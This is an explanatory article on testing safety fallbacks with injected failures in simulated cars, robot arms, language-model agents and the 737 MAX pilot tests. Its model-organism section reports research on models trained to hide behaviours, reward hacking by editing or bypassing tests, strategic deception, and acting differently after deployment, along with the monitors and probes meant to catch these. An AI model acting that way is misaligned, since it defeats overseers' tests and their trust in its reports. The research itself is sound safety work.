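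Using the driving model's lane detection adds another possible connection. Suppose the driving model both misses an obstacle and gets the lanes wrong. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error causes an unsafe action directly, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues derive the total probability of an unsafe action for each design:

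- Perception Simplex: f₁
- *Synergistic Simplex*: f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁)
- no safety layer: f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁)

With invented values of f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the results are 20%, 56% and 92%. Bansal and colleagues describe the extra risk of the new design as marginal and exclude such double failures from its guarantee. In this example, the extra risk is large when a double failure happens, so it is small overall only if double failures are rare.

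How often the two errors occur together depends on whether they share a cause. Bansal and colleagues count lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output, but both start from the same sensor data. If the model misses an obstacle in one scene out of 1,000 and gets the lanes wrong in one out of 100, independent errors would coincide in one scene out of 100,000. If glare causes every missed obstacle and also spoils lane detection each time, the errors would coincide in one scene out of 1,000, a hundred times as often.

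To test for this, the tester has to degrade the data both functions share and let each produce its own errors. That requires a realistic model of glare or a dirty scanner, a difficulty that replaying commands avoids.

### Writing errors into the list of vehicles

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, inject errors one step earlier, into the information about other vehicles that perception sends to the driving controller. They call these errors hallucinations, by analogy with false but plausible output from language models. Unlike a replay, this method lets the controller react to the wrong information.

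A simulated car had to cross a one-way street where five other vehicles had the right of way. The researchers ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with the injection software switched on, and compared the odds of a collision.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to no injection |
|---|---|
| A vehicle is missing | 5.20 |
| Vehicles in one part of the view are missing | 4.92 |
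| Positions are rotated | 2.52 |
| A non-existent vehicle appears | 2.23 |
| Information arrives late | 1.81 |
| Distances are too long or too short | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

The size and direction of an error mattered as much as its type. Rotating the positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, whereas rotating them to the left had no significant effect at any of the four angles. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. The traffic came from only one side, so a different junction might reverse the result for left and right. Testing one rotation at one junction therefore reveals little about rotation errors in general.

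The ratios also depend on how often the software injected errors, which the researchers set at five probabilities from 1% to 50%. The odds of a collision didn't change significantly at 1% or 5%, but they were 8.53 times as high at 50%. The figures in the table average over these settings, which the researchers chose to cover a wide range, not to match the error rate of a real perception system.

The timing of the errors is less realistic than their variety. In half of the tests, the software decided anew in each 14.5-millisecond cycle whether to inject the error. Even at a probability of 50%, the chance that a vehicle stays missing for a given 40 cycles (0.58 seconds) is about one in a trillion, so the vehicle flickers instead of disappearing. In the other half, the software decided once per run, so any error lasted the whole run. Neither method produces a vehicle that disappears for two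 seconds and then returns. Nascimento and colleagues mention error models that learn from production data how errors persist over time, which could fill this gap.

One of their results is hard to attribute to the injected errors. The car's smallest distance to another vehicle averaged 8.62 metres without injection, and 1.73 metres less in the tests that decided once per run whether to inject an error. Given the five injection probabilities, only about 18% of those runs should have contained an error. If the rest matched the runs without injection, the distance in the runs with errors would have had to fall by an average of 9.5 metres, which is more than the original 8.62. Switching on the injection software may have changed something else, such as the timing of the control program. The collision results are more plausible, because the odds of a collision rose with the probability of injection.

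This kind of test can show which perception errors are most dangerous for a controller, and so which ones a monitor most needs to detect, but not whether a monitor would detect them. The vehicle list comes from the simulator's record of the scene, with some sensor error added, so there is no perception network whose confidence scores or internal features a monitor could examine.

### Robot arms that finish the job unsafely

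Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, bring several of these methods together in tests of simulated robot arms. They inject eight kinds of fault:

- hiding an object from the camera
- deleting an object from the written instruction
- swapping two roles in the instruction
- moving an object
- changing its friction
- overriding a gripper command
- delaying an arm's actions
- changing when one arm releases an object during a handover

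They tested two trained control models on six tasks, giving 12 model-task pairs. Five of the faults apply to all 12 pairs. The two instruction faults each apply to six pairs, because only one of the models takes instructions, and the handover fault applies to two. This makes 60 + 12 + 2 = 74 admissible combinations of task, model and fault.

In the main comparison, EAST planned 600 tests over five repetitions and covered all 74 combinations each time. It obtained valid evidence for 63 of the combinations, meaning that the records confirmed the fault and were complete enough to judge the outcome. In all the records Tian and colleagues pooled, overriding the gripper was the only fault with invalid runs, so the 11 missing combinations probably all involve that one kind of fault.

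Of the 515 valid runs, 182 violated a safety requirement, and in 82 of these the robot still completed its task. A monitor that triggers the fallback only when the task fails would have missed 45% of the unsafe runs, because a robot can drop, hit or misplace something before it finishes.

Not all of these violations are serious. In one run, the researchers changed "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot released the container more than 5 centimetres horizontally or 3 centimetres vertically from its target, which counts as a violation, but then completed the original task. The figure of 82 shows that a robot can complete its task and still commit a safety violation, but it doesn't measure how often a robot would hurt someone or break something.

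It is also uncertain how many of the violations the injected faults caused. The 600 comparison runs without a fault recorded no safety violations, but EAST classifies a run as a safety failure only if the robot encountered the intended challenge, and a run without a fault contains no such challenge. In an earlier experiment with 200 runs per fault, violations occurred in either 33.5% or 34% of runs for each of five very different faults, including a swapped instruction and changed friction. Such similar rates might mean that the tasks influenced the outcome more than the faults did. Applying the same safety rules to fault-free runs, without requiring a challenge, would show how many violations happen anyway.

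Covering more combinations didn't reveal more kinds of failure. Random selection from the permitted faults obtained valid evidence for only 53 to 59 combinations, depending on the repetition, but found 39 distinct failure patterns, compared with EAST's 27. EAST is better for showing which faults a test has covered, but random selection was better at finding weaknesses in this experiment.

### From the simulator to a physical machine

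Tian and colleagues leave tests on physical robots to future work and warn that contact forces, motion, sensing, controller timing and the consequences of a failure can all differ from the simulation. They repeated eight selected runs ten times each, with a different random seed for the control model each time, and all 80 repetitions reproduced the original safety-relevant behaviour. The results are therefore repeatable within the simulator, but this does not show that they are realistic.

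Results from the simulated delay fault may not apply to a real robot. EAST measures the delay in calls to the control model, not in seconds. A delay of four calls lasts 0.2 seconds if each call takes 50 milliseconds and 0.8 seconds if each takes 200. A simulator can also pause the scene while the model computes, but in the real world a slipping object keeps falling. To repeat the test on a physical arm, the tester would have to decide how many seconds the simulated delay represents.

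Some test benches combine real and simulated parts. Abboush and colleagues connect a real automotive control unit, steering wheel and pedals to a simulated vehicle and alter the signals on the network between them in real time. This can reveal that the control unit responds too late, a delay that might not appear with a simulated controller. The vehicle's motion is still simulated, so the bench can't show whether real tyres would grip during a stop.

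The driving experiments are further from real driving conditions. Bansal and colleagues used clear weather, daylight and no other traffic, and Nascimento and colleagues used a simplified controller at a single junction. Neither experiment included a physical car, so the crash rates and odds describe only the simulated cars.

A useful comparison between simulated and physical tests would inject the same faults in both and compare the outcomes fault by fault. Suppose a fallback fails on four of 20 faults in the simulator and on four of the same 20 on a test track. The success rate is 80% both times, but if the two sets of four don't overlap, the simulator predicted none of the track failures. Safety also limits which faults testers can try on a track, so they would naturally choose a soft obstacle and a low speed. If the simulator and track agree under those conditions, that is only weak evidence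 that they would agree on an emergency stop at twice the speed, where the car needs about four times the braking distance and its tires may lose grip.

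## Injected failures in language-model systems

A language-model agent is a model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, such as a booking system or a database, and receives their replies as text. A tester can therefore copy a tool failure exactly. If the tester's program returns the same "service unavailable" message that a broken booking system would return, the agent gets identical input in both cases. Testers have more difficulty choosing which replies to inject and imitating failures that begin inside the model, where there is no tool reply to copy.

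When a tool call fails, an agent can retry it, switch to another tool or model, ask a person, or stop. Retrying suits a brief network fault, but if a flight-booking system made the reservation and the confirmation got lost, a retry books the flight twice. Switching helps only if the replacement doesn't depend on the same failed service. Asking a person or stopping is safer when the agent can't undo its actions, though an agent that stops halfway through a rebooking may already have cancelled the customer's old flight. Each of these fallbacks needs a trigger, such as an error message, which a wrong answer in the right format doesn't provide.

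### Faults between an agent and its tools

Most injectors sit between the agent and its tools. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes one for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. For each call, the injector reads the tool's name and arguments, decides whether to inject a fault, alters or delays the reply, and records what it did. One setting passes every reply through unchanged, so testers can check whether the injector disturbs the agent even without a fault. This control would have helped in Nascimento and colleagues' driving experiment, where just switching on the injection software may have changed the results.

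Injected errors can still be simpler than real ones. When the injector in *ReliabilityBench* (2026) returns an error message, it doesn't run the tool. A real timeout doesn't show whether the tool finished the job before the connection failed. An agent that always retries would do well in this test but might make double bookings in real use.

As with repeated training steps on faulty chips, a test overstates how well retries work if it gives each attempt an independent chance of failing. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects faults at each tool step with a fixed probability of up to 0.5 and changes the random seed with each recovery attempt. At a probability of 0.3, a call and two retries would all fail only 2.7% of the time, but during an hour-long outage they would all fail every time.

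The mix of injected faults also affects the overall pass rate. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations on 12 types of fault, ten times each. The agents passed 92% of the tests with tool-execution faults and 92% of those with security faults, but only 48% of those with data-quality faults. The overall pass rate of 77% counts each type equally, so it would be too high an estimate for a service whose tools mostly fail by returning bad data.

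### Faults in systems of several agents

Chaos engineering is the practice of deliberately disrupting a system to see how it copes. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied it to five applications in which three to five agents work together on tasks such as writing a database query or drafting a book. An earlier tool, ChaosLLM, injected faults only between a single agent and its tools. Zhang and colleagues also placed interceptors between agents, between each agent and its model, and at the guardrails, which are checks that block forbidden requests.

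The tester specifies which boundary to intercept, which input and call to act on, and what change to make. The interceptor can delay a reply, raise an error, replace the content, repeat a call, override a guardrail's verdict or send a task to the wrong agent. None of this requires changes to the agents' code.

To isolate the effect of each fault, the researchers ran every agent on the same locally hosted model, Qwen3.5-9B, with random sampling switched off, and paired each faulty run with a clean run on the same input. For faults such as an endless loop, the interceptor repeats a call with special arguments, so the loop appears in the log without affecting the text the model generates. This gives a clean label but omits the way a real loop's repeated results may fill the model's context (the text it can take into account) and degrade everything it does afterwards.

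When a fault takes effect, the injector writes the fault's type and location to a separate record. An automatic audit then compares the run with its paired fault-free run and checks for the expected signal, which for a loop is at least three identical calls. If the signal was missing, the researchers repaired the injection instead of dropping the case. The signal was weak for delays between agents. The injected delay was about 15 seconds, but the measured difference ranged from −3 to +26 seconds because the receiving agent's working time varied.

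The result was 250 faulty and 25 clean runs. Five language models then tried to diagnose each run from its log, choosing from the ten fault types and "no fault". The best, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right fault in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It named both the fault and the affected component in 22%. Its top three guesses included the right fault in 85 runs, and 47 of these were tool failures or timeouts between agents, which leave an explicit error in the log. It managed only four out of 25 for corrupted tool output and one out of 25 for bypassed guardrails.

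These figures measure diagnosis, not whether a fallback works. An agent that stops only has to detect that something is wrong, while one that chooses between a retry and a different tool must also diagnose the fault to some extent.

The guardrail result is hard to interpret. The audit should confirm that the guardrail passed a request it ought to have blocked. But giving the diagnosing model the clean run as well didn't help, and Zhang and colleagues explain that the guardrail passes harmless requests in the clean run too. If a request was harmless, overriding the verdict changed nothing, so there was no failure to detect.

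### Whether the agent could have noticed

An agent can trigger its own fallback if it notices that a tool's reply is false. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined when agents get the chance to notice. It tested five models on customer-service tasks, using only tasks that a model had already solved without a fault. The injected fault took effect in 1,189 of 1,191 runs.

In one type of test, the airline's system reports that it has changed a reservation when it hasn't. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again. In the main analysis, agents relied on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs, a failure rate of 72%. Of those 101 agents, 17 had seen the unchanged reservation before relying on the confirmation, 27 saw it afterwards, and 57 never saw it. The failure rate therefore combines agents that ignored contrary evidence with a much larger number that hadn't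 seen any. Forcing agents to re-read the reservation after every change might help those that hadn't seen the evidence but would do little for those that ignored it.

The models differed greatly. DeepSeek-v4-pro never re-read the reservation and relied on the false confirmation in all 30 runs. GPT-5.6-luna re-read it first in all 29 runs and made the mistake once. In a separate comparison, removing a cue that prompted agents to re-read the reservation raised the failure rate from 66% to 100%. The injected fault was the same in both conditions, so a small difference between the test interface and the real one could make the result useless.

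Agents often failed to catch a fault even when they could see the evidence of it. In another test, the injector moved a return flight to a date before the outbound flight. The agent could see both dates, but all five models accepted the impossible date in all 149 runs.

Automatic scoring can add its own error. He and colleagues used a language model as a judge, giving it a description of the injected fault and asking whether the agent had relied on the false information. The judge wrongly answered yes for 16 of the 20 faulty runs in which the agent had not relied on the information, but for only five of 32 clean runs. The judge seems to have responded to the presence of the fault instead of the agent's behaviour, which would make agents look worse than they are.

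### Failures that begin in the model

Zhang and colleagues deliberately exclude mistakes in the model's reasoning, which make up many of the failures in real runs. Cemri and colleagues (2025) compiled a well-known catalogue of such failures, called MAST. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), the catalogue lists 14 failure modes and draws on more than 1,600 annotated runs of seven multi-agent frameworks. The modes fall into three groups: poor system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of results.

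*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies this catalogue to a different set of agent runs. The table compares some of the paper's rates with the faults in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

| Failure in real runs | Rate | Closest injected fault | What the injected fault leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a step without progress | 15.7% | Forced repetition of a tool call | The model's own reason for repeating it |
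| Disobeying the task instructions | 11.8% | None | |
| Approving a wrong result | 9.1% | Guardrail verdict changed to "pass" | The checker's mistaken reasoning |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% | None | |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% | None | |
| Stopping too early | 6.2% | None | |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | Timeout between agents | The message arrived, so the log shows no error |

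These rates describe one project's agents, and the mix of failures can be very different elsewhere. In *MAESTRO* (2026), 75% of failures in multi-agent systems were plausible-looking but unusable answers with no error signal. *MASLab* (2025) found that 57% of one framework's failures on mathematics problems, when it ran on an older, smaller model, were formatting errors that prevented it from giving any final answer. A simple monitor would catch most of these formatting errors but almost none of the plausible-looking answers, so a tester can't calculate coverage from another system's mix of failures.

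Catalogues of failed runs leave out successful recoveries. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) builds its taxonomy only from runs that ended with a wrong answer. This excludes runs in which one agent misread a message but another corrected the mistake and the final answer was right. Those runs would show which failures the existing safeguards can handle.

Testers can imitate some of the missing modes by changing the model's output. AgentChaos, another 2026 tool that He and colleagues cite, injects faults into the replies that an agent receives from its language model. This can reproduce a single wrong message, but the model still works normally and may correct the mistake in the next step. A model that had misinterpreted its instructions would probably keep making the same mistake, and testers have to change the model itself to reproduce that.

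### Models trained to misbehave

To test a monitor against a persistent failure, researchers often train a model to misbehave and check whether the monitor catches it. They call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and flies that biologists study. It stands in for a model that came to misbehave on its own.

The main advantage of injecting a failure is that the researchers know what is wrong with the model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that in natural cases the truth is often unknown and other influences are hard to control. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or a secret political loyalty. The models don't admit to the behaviour when asked. An auditing agent investigates each model, and the researchers can check the agent's conclusion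 against the known answer. Other teams can repeat the test on the same models.

Natural examples are also scarce. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) required examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Research agents rarely did this when told not to, and the hacks that occurred were of only a few types. The researchers therefore inserted hacks into the records of 128 runs, which let them choose the type and position of each. They also included 41 runs with natural hacks.

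As with other substitute faults, the cause of the misbehaviour doesn't affect a monitor that only checks whether an agent has edited its own tests. Other monitors read the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes text. A trained-in fault is a fair test of these monitors only if it also produces activations like those of a real failure.

### Traces left by training

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a strong reason to doubt that a monitor that detects injected failures will also detect real ones. The paper studied 33 constructed models, each given extra training on one narrow subject. The researchers compared each model's activations with the original model's on seemingly unrelated text, and the differences revealed the subject of the extra training. For instance, a model trained on false facts about baking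 might show traces of baking while processing text about football. These traces were far stronger than those of ordinary chat training, so a monitor could pass a test on such models by detecting the artificial training.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They gave small models one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the topic was military, and used seven training methods for each habit. They adjusted the training so that nearly all models with the same habit showed it about equally often, but the success of four tools for reading activations still varied widely with the training method.

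The most realistic of the seven methods added the habit to the data from the model's original training, and it often produced the models in which the habit was hardest to detect. Training a fresh model on the answers of one that already had the habit usually hid it even better. A tester who uses only one training method therefore can't tell how much of the result is due to the monitor and how much to the method.

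Artificial training can also make a test too hard, because it may damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models trained to give yes-or-no answers according to a hidden rule. The models' chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's score. Wang and colleagues retrained them with a gentler method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The models whose general abilities recovered most also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words.

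They also propose reducing the damage by averaging the weights of the original model, W₀, with those of the trained one, W₁:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

At q = 0, the result is the original model, and at q = 1 it is the trained model, with the full behaviour and all the side effects. The tester looks for a value in between that keeps enough of the behaviour but reduces the side effects.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether realism makes hidden behaviour harder or easier to find because they define realism differently. For Szablewski and colleagues it means a realistic training process, while for Wang and colleagues it means staying close to the original model. Wang and colleagues also reanalysed 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models and found that those that kept more general knowledge were easier to read with the logit lens (a correlation of 0.76). But a model that learns to misbehave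 during months of ordinary training might change in many other ways as well, so closeness to the original isn't necessarily realistic. Settling the matter would require a comparison with a model that came to misbehave by itself, which neither study includes.

### From constructed to natural cases

There may be no natural cases of the most worrying kind of misbehaviour to compare injected failures with. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. False statements produced by training or prompting may not meet that definition. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only have learned an automatic response, and a model prompted to play a liar may just be following instructions. Some prompts also seem to change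 what the model believes, so that its false statements are honest mistakes.

More training doesn't remove the problem, because researchers still have to establish what the trained model believes. Deception "in the wild" can be even harder to label, since it has more possible explanations. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors developed on simple cases might work on strategic deception, but they object that nobody can currently test this. The objection is weaker for a fallback that only has to respond to forbidden actions, because a tester can label those without knowing the model's intentions.

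Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested transfer between simpler kinds of deception. Llama-3.1-70B told some lies on instruction and others spontaneously, when a scenario merely gave it an incentive. Luikham trained probes, small classifiers that read activations, on one kind of lie and tested them on the other. Probes trained on spontaneous lies were 98% accurate on instructed ones. The best set-up trained on instructed lies was 89% accurate on spontaneous ones, compared with 93% for probes trained on spontaneous lies.

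That loss is small, but it became much larger when the probes also had to identify the type of deception. Probes trained on instructed lies correctly classified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. They still recognised 99.5% of honest answers, so an operator who watched only for false alarms would not notice the problem. Luikham tested a single model and did not confirm that the scenarios, which another language model wrote, were realistic.

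Other experiments show uneven transfer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four but did poorly on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* that a mismatch between a lie detector's training data and the data it monitors can raise false alarms to impractical levels. If false alarms kept triggering a fallback, its operators would probably make the detector less sensitive, so it would miss more real lies.

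A compromise is to give a model an opportunity to misbehave and let it develop the misbehaviour itself. In a 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models in environments that allowed cheating. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, the models learned to cheat and also became misaligned in broader ways, such as following the rules during training but not after deployment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses a smaller environment of 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. A model can pass the tests by ending the program before they run or by copying the expected answers into its code. The researchers also trained a control model in a version without these loopholes. Comparing the two models could help a tester separate the traces of cheating from those of training in general.

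This is closer to a natural case than training on examples of cheating, which *Countdown-Code* (2026) criticises as artificial. But in both the Anthropic study and *Shallow Beliefs*, the prompt contained hints about the loopholes. A model that discovers a loophole without hints may have different activations when using it.

Collections of natural cases have their own bias. *Aligning Autoresearch* used GPT-5.6 Sol to screen records for hacks before people checked them, so its collection lacks any hacks that the model missed. A monitor based on a similar model would probably do better on this collection than in real use. Results from one collection also may not hold for another, which is why *RH-Detect* (2026) combines eleven public datasets and compares detectors across them. Natural cases are also few. Even if a monitor caught all 41 hacks in *Aligning Autoresearch*, and they were a random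 sample, its true miss rate could still be as high as 7%.

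## Staged failures when the fallback is a person

Backup software reads a fixed set of signals, so a tester can list everything a substitute fault has to reproduce, but a tester can't write a complete list for a human fallback. A pilot can notice any light, sound, vibration or force in the cockpit, including those unrelated to the component under test. Expectations also matter, because an engine failure is harder to handle several hours into a quiet flight than in an exercise where the pilot has just been told to expect one.

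In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, investigators could compare a staged failure with three flights on which the real one occurred.

### Boeing's simulator tests

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous generation of 737s. During development, Boeing found that the engines and their housings pushed the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). It added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to lower the nose by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface on the tail. MCAS was conventional automation, not AI. It acted in manual flight with the flaps retracted whenever one sensor's reading of the angle of attack exceeded a threshold. The pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with their trim switches, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

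If MCAS acted when it shouldn't, the crew was the fallback. Under the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, pilots hold the control column firmly, switch off the autopilot, use two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's motor, and then adjust the stabilizer by hand.

In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed Boeing's assessment of this fallback. In a flight simulator, Boeing moved the stabilizer at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column become heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it was evaluating how pilots responded to the movement "regardless of underlying cause", so it didn't simulate a faulty angle-of-attack reading.

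That choice removed the failure's other symptoms. The same faulty reading activates the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also makes the captain's airspeed and altitude displays disagree with the first officer's, which sets off two more alerts. None of these effects appeared in the simulator tests or in the stabilizer safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed.

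Boeing classified the hazard as "major", the second-lowest of four classes, meaning that it should rarely happen and could reduce control or redundancy or increase the crew's workload. The classification depended on Boeing's conclusion that pilots would readily notice the movement, could return the aircraft to level flight with the control column or the trim switches, and would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer. The class determined which safety requirements the supporting systems had to meet, so Boeing's optimism about the pilots weakened those requirements.

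The simulator sessions also relied on assumptions about the pilots, including that they would act immediately to reduce the force on the column and would follow the procedures they had memorised. The sessions could have tested this behaviour instead. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its aircraft, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

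### Three flights with a faulty reading

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019. The NTSB compared both crashes with the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, on which a different crew had the same problem and landed safely. The stick shaker and both disagreement alerts activated on all three flights.

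| Flight | Gap between the two angle-of-attack sensors | Crew's response to the stabilizer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight | About 20° | Countered several movements with the trim switches, then used the cutout switches | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements with the trim switches, the last few only partly | All 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | About 59° | Countered two movements, then used the cutout switches but apparently switched the motor back on before the crash | All 157 people died |

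None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely countered several movements before the captain set the cutout switches. The captain then moved them back to normal, saw the problem return almost at once, and set them again.

The previous flight also shows how much easier the simulator task was. Its crew worked through checklists for unreliable airspeed, the altitude disagreement and a runaway stabilizer. In the simulator, the moving stabilizer was the only symptom, so the pilots had one problem to diagnose, while the crews on the real flights had to decide which of several problems to deal with first. The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can exceed a person's mental resources and narrow their attention.

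The stabilizer's movement may also have been harder to recognise. One of Boeing's conclusions concerned continuous nose-down movement, but on these flights the stabilizer moved for about ten seconds, the pilots reversed it, and it moved again. Pilots may take longer to conclude that the stabilizer is running away when their corrections keep working.

### What the tests can and can't explain

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions "did not adequately consider" the effect of multiple alerts on pilots. This finding concerns the safety assessment and doesn't establish what caused the crashes. The NTSB said in a press release that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions, because that was a matter for the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations.

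The design of MCAS also contributed to the crashes, in ways unrelated to the simulator tests. MCAS relied on one sensor even though the aircraft had two, and it kept repeating its command after the pilots reversed it. If it had compared the sensors, a gap of 20° or 59° between their readings would probably have stopped it from acting, and the crews would have had the alerts but no runaway stabilizer. A more realistic test might have exposed the weakness of the human fallback, but Boeing would still have had to change the design, the procedures or the training.

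The three flights also don't prove that the alerts delayed the crews. Proving that would require comparing how similar crews respond to the same stabilizer movement with and without the alerts. Two crashes in three flights are a poor basis for estimating how often crews would fail, since the crashes were the reason for the investigation. The reason to consider the lack of alerts in the staged failure a serious flaw is that a single fault produced both the stabilizer movement and the alerts, so they were certain to occur together.

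The choice of pilots can bias a test in the same direction. Boeing's 2016 simulator tests used test pilots, according to Aerospace America's *Testing must gauge pilot responses to flight deck alerts*. *Managing the Unexpected* (Werfelman, 2023) describes a small study in which airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to signs of unreliable airspeed. If that difference holds more generally, a test pilot is a poor substitute for the person who will be the fallback.

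### The recommendations and the response

The NTSB made seven recommendations, all to the FAA:

- Require Boeing to consider how all the alerts that a failure might cause would affect pilots of the 737 MAX, and to improve the design, procedures or training where necessary.
- Require the same for all other large passenger and cargo aircraft with US certification.
- Inform foreign regulators and encourage them to check their own processes.
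- Develop methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
- Build those methods into regulations and guidance.
- Develop design standards for tools that show pilots which problem to deal with first.
- Require those tools on aircraft.

The first two directly address the flaw in Boeing's substitute, since an engineer has to start from the underlying fault to know which alerts it would cause. This makes testing more expensive, because one simulator exercise could no longer represent every fault that could move the stabilizer. A faulty sensor, a software bug and a short circuit, for example, might each produce different alerts.

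The last two would make the crew's task easier. The NTSB saw a similar problem in the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which blocked airspeed probes triggered a series of messages. French investigators concluded that these messages didn't let the crew diagnose the blockage quickly or connect it with the right procedure.

Aerospace America reported that the FAA initially welcomed the recommendations and said it would review them. The FAA has since funded research on the subject. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that written procedures will eventually fall short because complex aircraft can enter more states than anyone can list in advance.

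Certification rules have changed too. The FAA's *N 8110.120* describes a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and the FAA to assess at several milestones whether changes have made a system novel or unusual. These assessments are relevant to MCAS because Boeing extended it from medium to low speeds during development. In a final rule that took effect in September 2024, the FAA (2024) also aimed to make the requirements for system safety assessments "more comprehensive and consistent". That aim is broader than the NTSB's concern with pilots, and an assessment could formally meet it while still relying on a simulator test without the alerts.

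Manufacturers have addressed the pilots more directly through their trade group, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA). Its review of the recommendations that followed the crashes (GAMA, 2023) covers topics including assumptions about crews, their response times and the choice of representative pilots. GAMA published a method for predicting crew errors in December 2024, listed on its *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* page, and a guide to selecting test pilots in December 2025. These documents give testers a method, but they don't show how well a crew will respond to any particular failure.

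### The same failure, expected and unexpected

Even when a simulator reproduces every alert, the results can be misleading if the pilots know what is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams tested this in 2013 with 18 active airline pilots in a realistic Boeing 747 simulator, using a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 2015) reports that all 18 pilots responded correctly when the emergencies matched their training exercises, but frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in unfamiliar forms.

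The perfect result came from a test that used the same substitute as the training. It showed that the pilots had learned the exercise, but not that they would recognise the emergency in another form. Similarly, Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2* says that pilots in a simulator quickly interpret the slightest abnormality during take-off as an engine failure, whereas real flights can bring many other surprises.

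The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference was due to surprise. The unfamiliar emergencies may also have been harder to recognise, and Casner and colleagues didn't report a check on whether the pilots were surprised. Landman, Groen and colleagues pointed out this gap and designed an experiment to fill it (*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, 2017). They gave 20 airline pilots the same stall twice, once as an announced exercise and once as a surprise. Half had the surprise first.

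After a briefing, the pilots practised eight recoveries, four of them from stalls. They knew the announced stall would come when they crossed a landmark after about three minutes. Before the surprise stall, they believed that the stall exercises were over and a new experiment on spatial disorientation had begun. The researchers asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale placed low in the cockpit. While they looked away from their instruments, a strong tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds and the simulator trimmed the nose up without their knowledge.

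| Result | Announced stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first response | 2.02 s | 4.12 s |
| Started by lowering the nose, without strong use of other controls | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose promptly and long enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
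| Average loss of altitude | 1,508 ft | 1,693 ft |

No pilot met more of the four procedural criteria in the surprise stall than in the announced one, and 14 met fewer. The response times are harder to interpret, because pilots who had looked away needed time to look back. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that this distraction probably affected the flight measurements. Distraction is a less convincing explanation for the pilots' choice of first action, which was also much worse in the surprise stall.

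Surprise made a large difference to whether the pilots followed the procedure, but all 20 still recovered from both stalls. Whether surprise mattered therefore depends on which of these the tester counts as success. A test of a human fallback has to define success by what the real situation would allow. The extra 185 feet of lost altitude would be harmless at cruising height but could be fatal just after take-off.

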